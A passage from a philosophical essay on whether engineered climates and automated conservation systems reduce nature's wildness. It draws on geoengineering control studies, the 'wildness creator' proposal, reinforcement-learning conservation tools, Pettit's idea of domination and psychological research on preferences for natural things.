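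Preston concluded that the main moral issue was responsibility. People who restore a wetland can usually deal with the side effects, but a climate programme would make people responsible for the ecology of the whole Earth and for compensating anyone it harmed. He was not sure that humans should accept that responsibility. He also suggested that Keith's warning about a managed planet may have reflected concern about this burden rather than a dislike of artefacts.

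### Wild, unpredictable and harmful

In the two tales, "the gap" covers several different things. A beaver's arrival in a restored marsh and a failed monsoon under an aerosol programme are both outside the plan, but the beaver acts for itself, while the monsoon fails partly because of what people put into the air. In the terms used here, the failed monsoon is wild because nobody steers it, but less natural than a drought that people had no part in. Someone who values nature's independence therefore has little reason to welcome it as a sign that nature is still at work.

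A natural process can also be predictable and still wild. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot control it. If forecasters could predict every flood on an undammed river, people could move out of the way and the river would be just as wild. Better predictions could therefore reduce the danger in the second tale without any loss of wildness, as long as people used them to protect themselves and not to redirect the rain.

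These distinctions weaken Preston's claim that restoration's greatest blessing is also the most worrying thing about solar geoengineering. Some of what escapes control is valuable, some is harmful, and much is neither. A defender of the first tale can welcome the beaver and regret the drought, as long as freedom from control adds value only to things that are good for other reasons.

### Does a controlled average make the planet an artefact?

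Lee defines an artefact as a thing that embodies human intentions, which is hard to apply to something that people control in only a few respects. The average temperature of an engineered Earth would embody an intention, but the path of a particular storm would not. Whether the planet as a whole becomes an artefact seems to depend on which of these one looks at.

Clark (2024), in *Why Conceptions of Scale Matter to Artificity Arguments in SRM Ethics*, uses ecological theories of scale to argue that the worry about turning the planet into an artefact rests on disputable premises. He draws on *discontinuity*, the idea that different processes organise nature at different scales, with breaks between them. The processes that shape a leaf, for example, are not small versions of the ones that shape a forest. He also draws on *panarchy*, which describes nature as linked cycles. Large, slow cycles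 limit small, fast ones, which can sometimes disrupt the large ones.

People could control the average temperature without controlling everything it affects, just as a central bank sets interest rates without running the shops. A pond in an engineered climate would still have its own predators, parasites and accidents.

Panarchy is less helpful to defenders of geoengineering. If slow, large processes set limits for fast, small ones, then whoever controls the climate also influences what can live in a pond. Preston attributes this idea to Keith, who holds that managing the skies amounts to managing the planet because the climate does so much to determine what happens to everything on it.

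Both sides can be right if control is different from influence. An engineered climate would influence every pond on Earth without controlling any of them. Every place would lose some naturalness, as it already has through warming, but most of the wildness lost would be at the scale of the whole planet. This can reassure someone who cares about the freedom of particular places, but not someone who values the climate itself as a process that nobody directs, because the operators would direct the average temperature.

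### Should Leopold's followers want it to work?

Aldo Leopold was an American forester and conservationist whose *land ethic*, published in 1949, asked people to see themselves as members of a community that includes soils, waters, plants and animals. In *What would Aldo Leopold think about geoengineering?*, Obst (2025) builds a case for aerosol injection on behalf of the wild, an idea he finds several influential supporters of the technology mention in passing. He then asks whether someone with Leopold's outlook should want the injection to "work" or to "fail". He admits that the question is too simple, but argues that either outcome should deeply trouble such a person, and calls this "the climate engineer's dilemma".

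Failure would be troubling because Leopold valued the variety of living things, and a failed programme could destroy much of it. "Thinking Like a Mountain", the essay Obst reinterprets, suggests one less obvious reason why success would be troubling too. As a young man Leopold shot wolves, believing that fewer wolves would mean more deer. He later saw mountains where the deer had eaten every bush and then starved. He wrote that a rancher who kills the wolves takes over their job of keeping the herd to a size the land can support.

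Killing wolves for the sake of deer can fail because it pursues one goal and ignores everything connected to it, much as an aerosol programme could hit its temperature target while the rains shift. Even if the rancher culls the herd perfectly in the wolves' place, the mountain now depends on him to keep culling. A successful aerosol programme would likewise take over a job that no one had to do before.

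But the two sides of the dilemma don't seem equally bad. Once a programme has started, someone who cares about wolves, deer and mountains should surely hope that it works, because failure would harm all of them and might not return the climate to its own course. Her regret about success is a reason to avoid needing the programme in the first place. Success is also a matter of degree. The ARISE-SAI runs worked for average temperature, less well for the North Atlantic, and failed on rainfall in some regions. The obvious remedy for such failures is to control more of the climate.

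### Better control leaves less wildness

If wildness is what escapes control, every improvement in control reduces it. Controllers are already designed to meet more goals than they once were. Before 2016, the controllers that Kravitz and colleagues review adjusted one quantity to meet one goal, such as a chosen global average. The team then added the other two temperature targets, partly because cooling one hemisphere more than the other can shift tropical rain. *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives* (Lee, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) later considered targets for rainfall and their trade-offs.

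There is a good reason for each step. When the rains fail in an engineered climate, a farmer can ask the operators to add her region's rainfall to their targets, whereas in a natural climate she has nobody to ask. If the operators could do this but refused, they would owe her an explanation. The harms in Preston's second tale would therefore create pressure to reduce the wildness he celebrates in the first.

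Physical limits would restrict operators' control of the climate. They cannot freely direct the winds that spread the particles, and a target for one region may conflict with a target for another. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) compares five injection strategies for reaching the same temperature, ranging from injection at a single point on the equator to controlled injection at several latitudes. None of these strategies would let anyone control the weather in each valley, so wildness would survive partly because engineers lacked the ability to remove it.

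This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on the first tale, because it seems to imply that a clumsy programme is better for wildness than a skilful one, and that people who love wild nature should hope climate science progresses slowly. Those who rely on the tale can reply that wildness is one good among several, and that a clumsy programme would damage the others. But they would then have to accept less wildness whenever better control prevented enough harm.

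Operators could also choose to leave some things alone. They could set smaller numbers in the correction rule, which would let the temperature drift further before the injections brought it back. A council could instruct its engineers to ignore any departure of less than half a degree, or to leave rainfall out of the targets even after they had learned to control it. The climate would then be wild within limits that people had set, much like a river inside the boundary of a national park. Unlike the park boundary, though, the temperature limit would trigger a correction whenever it was crossed.

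## Can an automated system keep a place wild?

Climate operators would have to decide what to control and what to leave alone. People who look after wild places already make that decision, and often intervene to undo what other people have done.

In their 2017 article "Designing Autonomy", the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis treated it as a paradox that reducing human influence "generally requires increasing levels of human management" (quoted in Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?*, 2020). They asked whether a machine could do the managing so that people could leave.

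### The wildness creator

Cantrell, Martin and Ellis called their imagined machine a *wildness creator*. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*, a review of the article, quotes their definition of a system that sustains wildness "by enhancing nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence". It would use deep learning, in which software finds patterns and strategies for itself instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It would work roughly as follows:

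1. **Sense.** Instruments track the plants, animals and water, and look for signs of people.
2. **Learn.** The software finds out from its own results which actions reduce human influence.
3. **Act.** Machines cancel traffic noise, block artificial light, filter out pollutants and remove visitors' litter.
4. **Hide.** The system conceals its work, so that visitors see a place that people seem never to have influenced.

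Engineers would build the first version of the wildness creator, but they would eventually be unable to understand its methods. The ecosystem would also develop into something that people had never created or maintained before. The wildness creator therefore differs from the managers of the second valley, who also hide their work but keep the valley close to a model.

Yong reports in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The Atlantic*, that the paper doesn't recommend such a system or claim that one will ever be technically, financially or politically possible at a meaningful scale. Cantrell told him that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek.

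Their serious purpose was to question how conservationists make decisions. Ellis thinks people who try to maintain natural places tend to "over-curate" them, so that everything conforms to what some human culture finds important. One of Yong's examples is the COTSBot, an underwater robot that Australian scientists designed to find crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kill them by injection. Elliot had defended protecting the reef from this starfish. Ellis replies that the starfish is a native species whose numbers sometimes surge, and he finds the idea of automatically killing many animals to protect nature "a little disturbing". A system that learned for itself might find approaches that would not occur to people.

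### Who sets the goal?

A system can learn new methods, but it still needs a definition of success. Go's rules define a win, which allowed the software that beat the world's best players to find moves that no human would have made. In *Decision Trees*, an essay in Real Life, Jason Rhys Parry points out that nobody has said what a "winning" ecosystem would look like. Parry fears that automation could turn programmers into ecological sovereigns who decide which species live or die.

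In *"New Wilderness" Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, a reply to the article in the same journal, Galaz and Mouazen (2017) argued that the algorithms should be transparent and that choosing a conservation goal always involves values. Inhabiting the Anthropocene lists some possible goals, such as protecting rare species, keeping common ones abundant, preserving a particular mix of species and maximising the benefits people get from an ecosystem. A wildness creator has no clear goal or limits, unlike a driverless car, which has a clear destination and must obey the rules of the road. For example, it is unclear whether the machine would be allowed to cull a native species that became unusually common.

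The demand for transparency conflicts with the plan to make the machine's operations hidden and unknowable. Part of the conflict is easy to resolve, because the machine could publish a record of every animal it killed without letting hikers see the drones. But a record of what the machine did might not explain why. The title of Ellis, Cantrell and Martin's (2017) answer, *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*, refers to two separate things. Inspectors who could only read the record would have transparency without control. If they found something terrible in it, they would want the power to change the machine's instructions, and people would then be managing the place again.

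Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, makes a different objection in Yong's article. Conservationists have learned that protection works only when people are invested in caring for their land, and he thinks the wildness creator conflicts with this lesson. Marco Fioretti, who writes Zona-M, adds that people could pollute as much as they liked if a machine always cleaned up after them. Both could be right about the effects on people, and Higgs gives a good reason to doubt that an automated reserve would last. But neither objection shows that the reserve would be less wild while it lasted.

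### What learning systems do now

The learning systems researchers have developed for conservation are much more modest. Many use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions lead to the highest total. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares this with *adaptive management*, in which people adjust their management as they learn from its results.

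Reinforcement learning could handle more detail than older mathematical methods. On the Tallapoosa River in the southern United States, scientists spent about ten years learning how to release water from a hydropower dam. Their mathematical model reduced the river's many species, changing temperatures and human uses to three possible conditions and four patterns of flow. A reinforcement learning program could train on millions of runs of a much more detailed simulation.

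People would still have to decide what to put in the simulation and what to reward. Chapman and colleagues call this "world-making", because a program that acts on a simplified picture of a river will change the real river to match that picture. They also ask who would be accountable for a bad decision a program reached by trial and error.

Newer work follows the same pattern. CAPTAIN is a program that chooses areas to protect or restore. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, it selects places where people will reduce farming, fishing or other disturbances, then tracks the results over thirty simulated steps. Because it leaves the recovery to the species themselves, it is more compatible with wildness than a machine that weeds and culls.

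*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) tests a new version of CAPTAIN on data about 583 marine species around New Zealand. The program could protect 17,000 map cells and chose fifty at a time. Without protection, 60 species were projected to be critically endangered and 12 endangered. With one of the new learning methods, the projection fell to five critically endangered and none endangered. These model estimates come from single training runs, and the simulated disturbances were too mild to change the outcome. Quintero Ossa and colleagues say such tools should inform human decisions and not carry out protection by themselves.

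*BoreaRL* (2025) simulates the management of northern forests, where storing carbon can conflict with keeping frozen ground from thawing. The best learning method scored 8.5 on a combined measure of the two goals. A fixed rule of keeping about 1,000 trees per hectare scored 4.3, another learning method scored 1.7, and a rule of leaving tree density unchanged scored −2.5. The simulation scores restraint like any other strategy, so it does well only if it stores carbon or protects frozen ground.

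*Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to a mathematical model, in this case of chronic wasting disease, a fatal illness of deer. Monitoring systems are closer to everyday use. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* describes EarthRanger, which combines live data from animals' collars, cameras and satellites and alerts human managers when an animal is in danger. People choose the goal in all these cases, and in most of them people would also carry out the decision.

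### One plant and three objectives

The choice of goal can matter more than the quality of the learning. Gimenez, Keller and Milleret (2026), in *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty*, show this with a formula for deciding how many wolves people in France may shoot:

score = (b − c) × number of wolves removed − α × probability that the population falls too low

Here *b* is the benefit of removing one wolf, such as less damage to livestock, and *c* is the cost, which can be ethical or political as well as financial. The weight *α* sets how much the risk to the population counts. If *α* is 100, for example, a 50% chance of falling below the safe number takes 50 points off the score. If *α* is zero and *b* is larger than *c*, shooting as many wolves as possible gives the highest score. If *c* is larger than *b*, shooting none does. Biologists can estimate how the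 population will change, but the weights reflect what the decision-makers value.

Suppose an automated system manages a meadow where four native plants used to cover 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the ground. Lupins have escaped from a garden and now cover 10% of the meadow. If nobody intervenes, they will eventually cover 60%. The system can sow, thin or remove any plant, and its designers are considering three objectives.

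**Maximise a biodiversity index.** One common index is the effective number of species:

effective number of species = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each plant's share)

The original meadow scored 3.3. If the lupins take ground evenly from the natives, their arrival raises the score to about 4.0 because they add a fifth species, but at 60% cover they would reduce it to about 2.5. The score is highest, at 5, when each species covers a fifth of the meadow. The system would therefore let the lupins double their present share and then hold them there. It would also thin the most common native plant and sow more of the rarest.

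The designers could leave introduced plants out of the index. The system would then remove the lupins, but it would still force the four native plants into equal shares, which they never had before.

If its goal were to stay close to a historical baseline, the system would remove every lupin and restore the native plants to their former proportions. If a run of wet years later favoured one native over another, it would reverse that change too.

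**Minimise outside influence.** This objective needs a measure of influence. Suppose that each year the designers count one unit for every per cent of the meadow that is covered by lupins or being treated. If removing the present lupins takes five years, the total is about 50 units, with none afterwards. Leaving them would eventually add 60 units every year, so the system should remove them and then stop.

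Now suppose the system arrived too late. Lupins already cover 60% of the meadow, and seed keeps blowing in from land the system can't reach, so it would have to treat the whole meadow every year. The loss from treatment would be 100 units a year, compared with 60 from leaving the lupins alone, so the system should do nothing.

| Objective | What happens to the lupins | What the system does afterwards |
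|---|---|---|
| Maximise the index | It holds them at a fifth of the meadow | Keeps all five plants equal |
| Match the baseline | It removes them | Reverses any later change |
| Minimise influence | It removes them if that is quick, and otherwise leaves them | Shuts down |

A system that maximises the index or matches the baseline may sometimes have nothing to do, but its objective gives no reason to shut it down. If it judges correctly and costs nothing to run, it can choose not to act whenever that is best, so keeping it on can't lower the expected score and may raise it. Shutting it down might be justified, but only to save money. When the objective is to minimise influence, the system's own work lowers the score, so the meadow can score better without it.

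This objective is not neutral either, because someone has to decide how a year of weeding compares with a year of lupins. The designers measured human effects, but Kaye defines wildness as freedom from human intent. Nobody intended the lupins to escape, so under Kaye's definition only the treatments would reduce wildness, and the system should never have started them. Under the designers' objective, it also matters how the lupins arrived. If a bird had carried the seed from the next mountain range, the spread would not be the kind of outside influence the designers had in mind, and the system should leave it alone. Under the other two objectives, the system's actions would be the same however the seed arrived.

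Of the three, minimising influence is closest to rewilding, which Arias (2024), in *The abandonment of the ideal of wilderness*, describes as an attempt to restore nature's spontaneous order instead of a lost wilderness. A wildness creator is instructed to counter *human* influence, which sounds like the same goal but differs if its designers don't count its own actions as human. Those actions then wouldn't count against its goal, so it should keep weeding indefinitely.

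### Is it still human shaping if nobody is in charge?

Suppose the designers of a wildness creator have died and nobody can change its instructions. Ellis gives a reason to think that human shaping has ended. He told Yong that the idea was "just intensive re-wilding", in which people replace a species that once had a great deal of control over its ecosystem. People deliberately released wolves in Yellowstone in the 1990s, but the wolves have chosen their own prey since then. A machine that nobody directs might act just as independently of the people who introduced it.

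A wolf kills an elk because it is hungry, and any benefit to young trees is a side effect. The machine, by contrast, compares the whole meadow with an objective and corrects the difference. The meadow is now one-fifth lupins, but it would have none if the designers had chosen the baseline instead of the index. Their choice still explains what grows there, although they no longer give orders.

A landowner's will can have the same effect. If it requires trustees to keep her park as it was in 1850, the park will still have her chosen form a century after her death. Both the park and the meadow would be artefacts on Lee's definition, because they embody a human intention.

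Learning mainly reduces the designers' influence over the system's methods. The Go program made surprising moves, but its designers had still set its goal, which was to win. Human influence would fade only if the machine could revise its goals so thoroughly that the original ones no longer made any difference. The meadow might then regain some naturalness, much as a restored marsh might after centuries without management.

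A meadow would not regain much wildness if a machine took over its management from people, because the machine would still control what could grow. The change should satisfy someone who objects only to *human* interference, but not someone who wants the meadow to develop without management.

Beavers complicate this answer. They keep the water behind a dam at a fairly steady level by repairing leaks, and no one thinks a beaver pond is less wild for it. So nonhuman control doesn't always reduce wildness. A defender of the answer can reply that beavers belong to the valley, since they depend on its trees, starve if they cut down too many, and can be eaten by wolves. The machine gets its power and its goal from outside the valley, and it can keep enforcing that goal no matter how badly the valley does.

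On this view, wildness is lost when control comes from outside, but an outsider can slowly become part of a place. Inhabiting the Anthropocene points out that the machine and the species it manages would probably evolve in response to each other. Fishing has already changed the size and age at which some fish mature. Plants might evolve to resemble the ones the machine spares, as some weeds have come to resemble the crops around them. After a hundred thousand years, a self-repairing machine might be as much a part of the valley as the beavers are. But for most of that time the valley's species would be evolving to suit the machine, which is not what people who wanted to leave the valley alone intended.

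### Is it enough for a manager to hold back?

Now suppose the machine is switched off but still works. A manager could restart it at any moment and give it any goal, but never does. Is the valley independent?

The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit has an argument about people that suggests it isn't. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he wants, but only for as long as the master allows it. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because he is at someone else's mercy. He calls this *domination*, and the same reasoning would apply to the valley as follows:

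1. A thing is independent only if its course does not depend on someone else's will.
2. A manager who can change the valley at any moment also decides, by holding back, that it will continue as it is.
3. So the valley's course depends on the manager's will.
4. So the valley is not independent, even if she never interferes.

The comparison with a slave fails in several ways. A slave can know he is in danger, and he may flatter his master or give up plans that might annoy him, whereas a river runs down the same bed whether or not there are drones in a shed. Pettit thinks a slave who does none of these things is still unfree, but even that slave has a will and choices that someone else could override, and a river has neither. Pettit's argument applies better to an AI system with unlimited power over a society, because the people in that society have wills.

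The argument is also too broad. Governments with dynamite and bulldozers could ruin almost any valley on Earth, so if the mere power to interfere removes independence, hardly any valley has been independent for a century, and the first valley would be no better than the second.

The most important difference is that interference can leave people free if it respects their interests, but it makes a valley less wild even if it respects the valley's interests. Pettit thinks a fair law interferes with citizens without dominating them if they can challenge it and it has to respect their interests. Suppose a court required the valley's manager to serve the valley's interests, including keeping its trees alive. She would then have to water the trees in every drought. This would satisfy something like Pettit's condition, since she could no longer do as she pleased, but the valley would be less wild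 because it would be under constant management.

What a manager would do still matters. Imagine two managers who have both left their valleys alone for fifty years. One has instructions to act if the forest shrinks by a tenth, which has never happened. The other would let the forest disappear. The valleys have equally natural histories, because neither manager has changed anything. But the first manager would stop the forest from becoming grassland, so the first valley has already lost some of its wildness, as a climate would if operators let it vary only within limits.

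So the second step of the argument needs changing. A manager's power reduces wildness to the extent that she is disposed to use it in response to what happens in the valley. A bulldozer that nobody plans to use hardly reduces wildness, but a machine that checks every tree each night and is ready to replace any that die reduces it a great deal, even in a year when no trees die.

Oversight matters when it leads to action, though some people may object even to the checking. *Unfettered Evolution*, an essay Mark Fisher co-wrote, describes wild nature as having developed "with no human oversight or management". But a biologist who counts birds from a distance and would never intervene does not change how the valley develops or limit what it could become.

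Pettit is also right that depending on someone's restraint is risky. The manager who would let the forest disappear may retire, and her successor may want to save it. Laws can reduce this risk. In 2011, two Americans successfully sued the government of Ecuador on behalf of the Vilcabamba River after road-building damaged it, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. But people must still decide what to ask for on a river's behalf, and they could ask a court for more management as well as less. Dismantling the machine would protect the valley's wildness more reliably than a promise not to use it, though it would leave nobody ready to help if the forest began to die.

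## Do people value non-interference for its own sake?

Some people would want the machine dismantled even if nobody could then save the forest. Psychologists can study how common that attitude is and why people hold it. Most of their experiments deal with food, medicine and other products. A researcher can tell people that a natural item and an artificial one are exactly alike, then test whether they still care which one they get.

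### The same water with a different history

Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has run many of these experiments. In *Naturalness judgments by lay Americans* (2006), he distinguishes two sorts of reason for preferring natural things. *Instrumental* reasons concern advantages, such as better health or less harm to the environment. *Ideational* reasons are that natural things are inherently better, morally or aesthetically. Americans usually give instrumental reasons, but many of those Rozin challenged ended up saying that natural was "just better".

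In 2004, Rozin and his collaborators tested whether people prefer natural things for instrumental reasons such as taste and health. In one comparison, described in *An Aversion to Intervention* (Cheng and Mukhopadhyay, 2024), participants strongly preferred a natural apple to a commercially grown one, and still preferred it after learning that the two tasted the same, were equally healthy and were chemically identical. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* (Rozin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that most Americans prefer a natural product to a non-natural one even when told that the two are chemically identical.

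For the 2006 study, Rozin recruited adults waiting alone at Philadelphia's main railway station and gave 97 of them a questionnaire about water and 99 a questionnaire about tomato paste. They read about a natural item, then the same item after a human change, and finally the item after a second change that cancelled the first. In one case, a processing plant took the minerals out of spring water and then put the same minerals back. People rated how acceptable each version was and how natural it was, from 0 (like a plastic toy car) to 100 (like a tree on a mountain peak that no human had ever visited). Each average below comes from 75 to 88 people.

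| Item and changes | Naturalness: original | After one change | After the reversal | Acceptability: original | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, minerals out and back in | 96.4 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 92.9 | 87.4 |
| Water, minerals in and back out | 94.3 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 90.8 | 82.9 |
| Tomato paste, sugar in and back out | 89.7 | 76.8 | 70.2 | 93.3 | 78.8 |
| Tomato paste, some sugar out and back in | 89.7 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 93.3 | 77.2 |

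The final version was identical to the original, but people rated it about 20 to 31 points less natural. They even rated it less natural than the version after one change, which differed in substance from the original. Only two of those four differences in ratings met Rozin's standard of statistical significance.

Naturalness depends partly on history, so a lower naturalness rating is not a mistake. The acceptability ratings are better evidence of whether that history makes the water *worse*, and they fell by only about 6 to 16 points. Part of the fall may come from the study's design, because everyone rated the original before the altered versions, which encourages people to mark some difference.

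A larger problem is that people may not believe the researcher. Rozin and colleagues acknowledge a 2012 study by Li and Chapman, which found evidence that most Americans do not accept that the natural and artificial items in such experiments are identical. Someone who suspects the plant left a trace of something in the water is still worrying about safety.

In their 2024 survey, Rozin and colleagues asked 301 American adults in five states that often have natural disasters to respond to 24 items about whether nature is benevolent. About 85% had an average score that favoured nature, and people affected by a natural disaster, directly or through family or friends, scored no lower than the rest. But ten of the items compared a natural thing with an artificial one that was equal to it in some stated way, such as two chemically identical vitamins, and many participants gave the neutral answer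 to these. One of the two percentages that Rozin and colleagues report for each item leaves out the neutral answers, which makes the preference for nature look more common than it is.

The preference for naturalness also weakens when health is at stake. Sydney Scott, one of Rozin's collaborators, says in WashU's *How morals influence food health decisions* (2026) that people often see naturalness as sacred and treat the slightest contact with anything unnatural as contamination, but are more inclined to choose an "unnatural" medicine, such as insulin or an antibiotic, to treat a disease. Preston made a similar judgement about dangerous natural warming. In both cases, people may value naturalness but think other things matter more.

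### From products to living things

*Challenging the Biomimetic Promise* notes that research on the preference for natural things has concentrated on products people eat or put on their skin, or on cases where the natural version looks, smells or feels different. Those findings may not apply to a valley. There are a few exceptions. Some evidence suggests that people would rather be injured by lightning than suffer the same injury from a fallen power line, and people also tend to judge a disaster worse if humans caused it. Blame could explain both results, since somebody should have maintained the power line.

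Ali, Klebl and Bastian (2026) tested a comparison closer to Elliot's example of the rebuilt dunes. In four experiments, with 150, 399, 246 and 188 participants, they measured how much moral standing people give to things that cannot feel, meaning how much those things matter morally in their own right. Participants consistently gave more moral standing to natural things than to human-made ones that looked exactly the same. The researchers linked this difference statistically to two beliefs about natural things, that they are valuable apart from their usefulness and that they come from processes humans cannot fully understand.

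This is good evidence that some people regard natural things as more than useful. It is weaker evidence that history alone makes the difference, because things that look alike, such as Hettinger's plastic trees and real ones, can differ inside. People also give moral standing to things that aren't natural. In *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, Bastian, Crimston and colleagues found across five studies that people sometimes give it to objects without feelings, including cultural ones. Someone who thinks a cathedral matters in its own right must have a reason other than the absence of human design.

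All these comparisons concern where a thing came from or what people have already done to it. None involves two valleys with the same past, only one of which is now managed. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people value naturalness than of how they value wildness.

### "Messing with nature"

People do raise the issue of control when they discuss geoengineering. Corner, Parkhill and colleagues (2013), in *Messing with nature?*, held day-long workshops in Birmingham, Cardiff, Glasgow and Norwich, with eleven members of the public at each. Recruiters told participants only that they would discuss responses to climate change. Facilitators avoided comparing any technology with a natural process until the last session, because facilitators in an earlier British exercise had likened stratospheric aerosols to a volcano and carbon-capturing machines to "artificial trees".

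Participants in all four workshops raised the idea of messing with nature without any prompting. What they said under that heading could express at least three different attitudes:

- **Fear of side effects.** Robert, in Glasgow, worried that carbon dioxide underground might be "storing up problems for future generations". (All the names are pseudonyms.)
- **Distrust of those in charge.** James, in Norwich, recalled scientists' assurances about myxomatosis, a disease that people used to kill rabbits. Mel, in Glasgow, imagined people abusing control of the climate to keep the rain off their holidays.
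- **Value placed on non-interference itself.** Fiona, in Birmingham, said that "the whole idea is to keep nature doing what nature does".

Even these examples are mixed. James complained about a side effect as well as about scientists, and Fiona also wanted to get nature "to do the best it can", which sounds more like management. Robert thought interfering on purpose was "a whole different ball game" from doing it by accident, so he had at least two objections. Other participants were more troubled by human character. Shona, in Norwich, said geoengineering was needed only because people would not stop being greedy.

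Many participants did not object at all. Mike, in Glasgow, said people had interfered with nature from the start. Martyn, in Cardiff, dismissed the idea of a natural order that humans must not disturb, and thought people had a responsibility to help nature repair itself. Corner and colleagues report that for every participant who saw controlling the climate as dangerous, another saw it as unavoidable or much like farming. Without the earlier comparisons to trees and volcanoes, participants also disagreed about which technologies were more natural.

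A sample of forty-four people can show which reasons occur to the public, but not how common each reason is. An open discussion also can't show what Robert would say about a programme if it were certain to be safe and he trusted the people running it.

### What "tampering" predicts

Surveys reach more people but leave the same uncertainty. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* reports two large surveys, one on nuclear waste and one on a possible disaster like Chernobyl. People who thought the technology tampered with nature also tended to think it was risky, and this belief predicted perceived risk much better than the dimensions researchers had traditionally used.

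Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2021) systematically reviewed such research in *Tampering with Nature*. They confirm that a sense of tampering strongly predicts how people judge the risk and acceptability of various technologies, including geoengineering, and is sometimes the strongest predictor. But they also found that nobody had clearly defined the concept, and that researchers measured it in different ways and often used it interchangeably with naturalness. They suggest that it is related to naturalness, morality and controllability.

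The belief that a technology tampers with nature is too broad a predictor to reveal a motive. If "tampering" partly means doing something that might get out of control, it will predict fear of accidents. If it partly means doing something wrong, a person who agrees that a technology tampers with nature has already expressed disapproval of it. People could also find a technology frightening first and call it tampering as a result.

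People can also agree that a technology is unnatural and still support it. In a European survey that Corner and colleagues cite, most respondents, including supporters of biotechnology, said that genetically modified crops and animal cloning threatened the natural order. Some of those supporters may have seen a real loss and thought it worth accepting, while others may not have minded.

### Eight reasons for opposition

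Organised opponents of solar geoengineering do sometimes appeal to nature itself. *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar geoengineering technologies* (2026) analyses policy documents, declarations and academic statements from governments, intergovernmental bodies, civil society groups and academics. It identifies eight reasons for opposition:

1. The risks and uncertainties of the schemes.
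2. Their failure to address the root causes of climate change.
3. The danger that they will delay emission cuts.
4. Likely violations of international law.
5. The entrenchment of unjust power relations.
6. The belief that nobody could govern the technology.
7. Technological hubris.
8. The violation of the Earth's integrity.

The last reason is the closest to a claim about the value of nature, although "integrity" could also mean that ecosystems work well, which would overlap with the risks. Hubris is a fault in the people who act. The other six would matter even to someone who saw no value in an undirected climate.

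The list of eight arguments shows which ones opponents use, but not how much each one moves them. Groups that want to persuade governments may emphasise risk and law because those arguments appeal to more people, just as Elliot advised opponents of mining to argue first that restoration does not work. Their statements could therefore understate how much they care about nature's independence. The researchers are also not neutral, since they summarise their findings in *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, on the website of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign against the technology. That is no reason to doubt that opponents use these arguments. However, the study does not cover the general public.

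### How to tell the motives apart

People with these three attitudes should respond differently when the facts change. A person who fears side effects should stop objecting once she is convinced the programme is safe. A person who distrusts the operators should stop if someone she trusts takes over. A person who values non-interference should keep objecting until the control ends.

An experiment could change these facts one at a time. Suppose researchers describe the same pleasant climate to everyone, but vary three details at random:

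- Scientists have either ruled out harmful side effects or warned that they are possible.
- The agency in charge has either a good record or a bad one.
- The agency either corrects the climate every year or only measures it.

This gives eight versions, and each participant would read only one, so that nobody is prompted to report a difference. The most useful comparison is between the two versions with no side effects and a trusted agency. If people like the climate less when the agency steers it than when the agency only measures it, fear of side effects and distrust of the agency are poor explanations. The researchers would still have to ask whether participants believed the description, because Li and Chapman's finding could apply here too. They would also have to offer "no difference" as an answer.

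Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because participants might object to the agency's arrogance and not to the loss of an undirected climate. To separate these objections, another version could replace the agency with an automatic system whose builders died long ago. Researchers could also measure the strength of the preference by making the unsteered climate worse in small steps and asking at what point people would accept steering.

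Rozin's experiments come closest to this design because he kept the water the same and varied only its history. But he did not vary who ran the processing plant, and he studied a finished product rather than a process under continuing control.

### What a preference can show

The evidence suggests that many people, at least in Western countries, care about how things came to exist, and that some of them say so even when a researcher has told them that the origin makes no practical difference. It does not show what share of the public would object to safe, trustworthy management of a valley or a climate.

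If many people want some places left alone, their preference can count in an account of welfare, but it does not show that they are right. Similarly, if nine in ten hotel guests would rather not sleep in room 13, the hotel has a good reason to skip the number, even though the room is no worse than the one next door.

People are wrong about some of nature's practical advantages. When Rozin and colleagues asked what percentage of deaths have natural causes, the average answer was about 61%, while the researchers' estimate from World Health Organization figures is 92%. Scott and Rozin's *Actually, natural is neutral* finds neither theoretical nor empirical support for the belief that natural things are generally better for human welfare. These errors undermine instrumental reasons for preferring nature, but they don't affect someone who accepts that a managed valley would be just as good for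 everyone and still prefers an unmanaged one.

Psychologists have also offered explanations for such preferences. Using experiments, surveys and data from 41 countries, Cheng and Mukhopadhyay found that people who believe strongly in hard work and self-reliance are more likely to prefer natural healthcare. The researchers attribute this to a general dislike of outside intervention. *The Earth is Alive* describes an experiment in which American city-dwellers watched one of three videos about the history of the Earth's ecosystems. Those whose video presented the Earth as a thoughtful person or a living animal later valued nature for its own sake more than those whose video presented it as an object.

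Explaining a preference in this way does not show that it is mistaken. A woman may hate cruelty because her parents taught her to, and cruelty is still bad. An explanation counts against a view when it shows that the view depends on a false belief. A viewer who came to value nature only because a video portrayed the Earth as a thoughtful person should reconsider, because the Earth is not a person. Someone who prefers the first valley because nobody directs it relies on a true belief, though she still has to say why the lack of direction matters.

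## Can an account based only on welfare register the loss?

One explanation of why it matters that nobody directs a natural process is that this makes somebody's life go better. A welfarist could then count the loss of an unmanaged valley as she counts the loss of a school or a clean well. Whether this explanation works depends on what welfare is.

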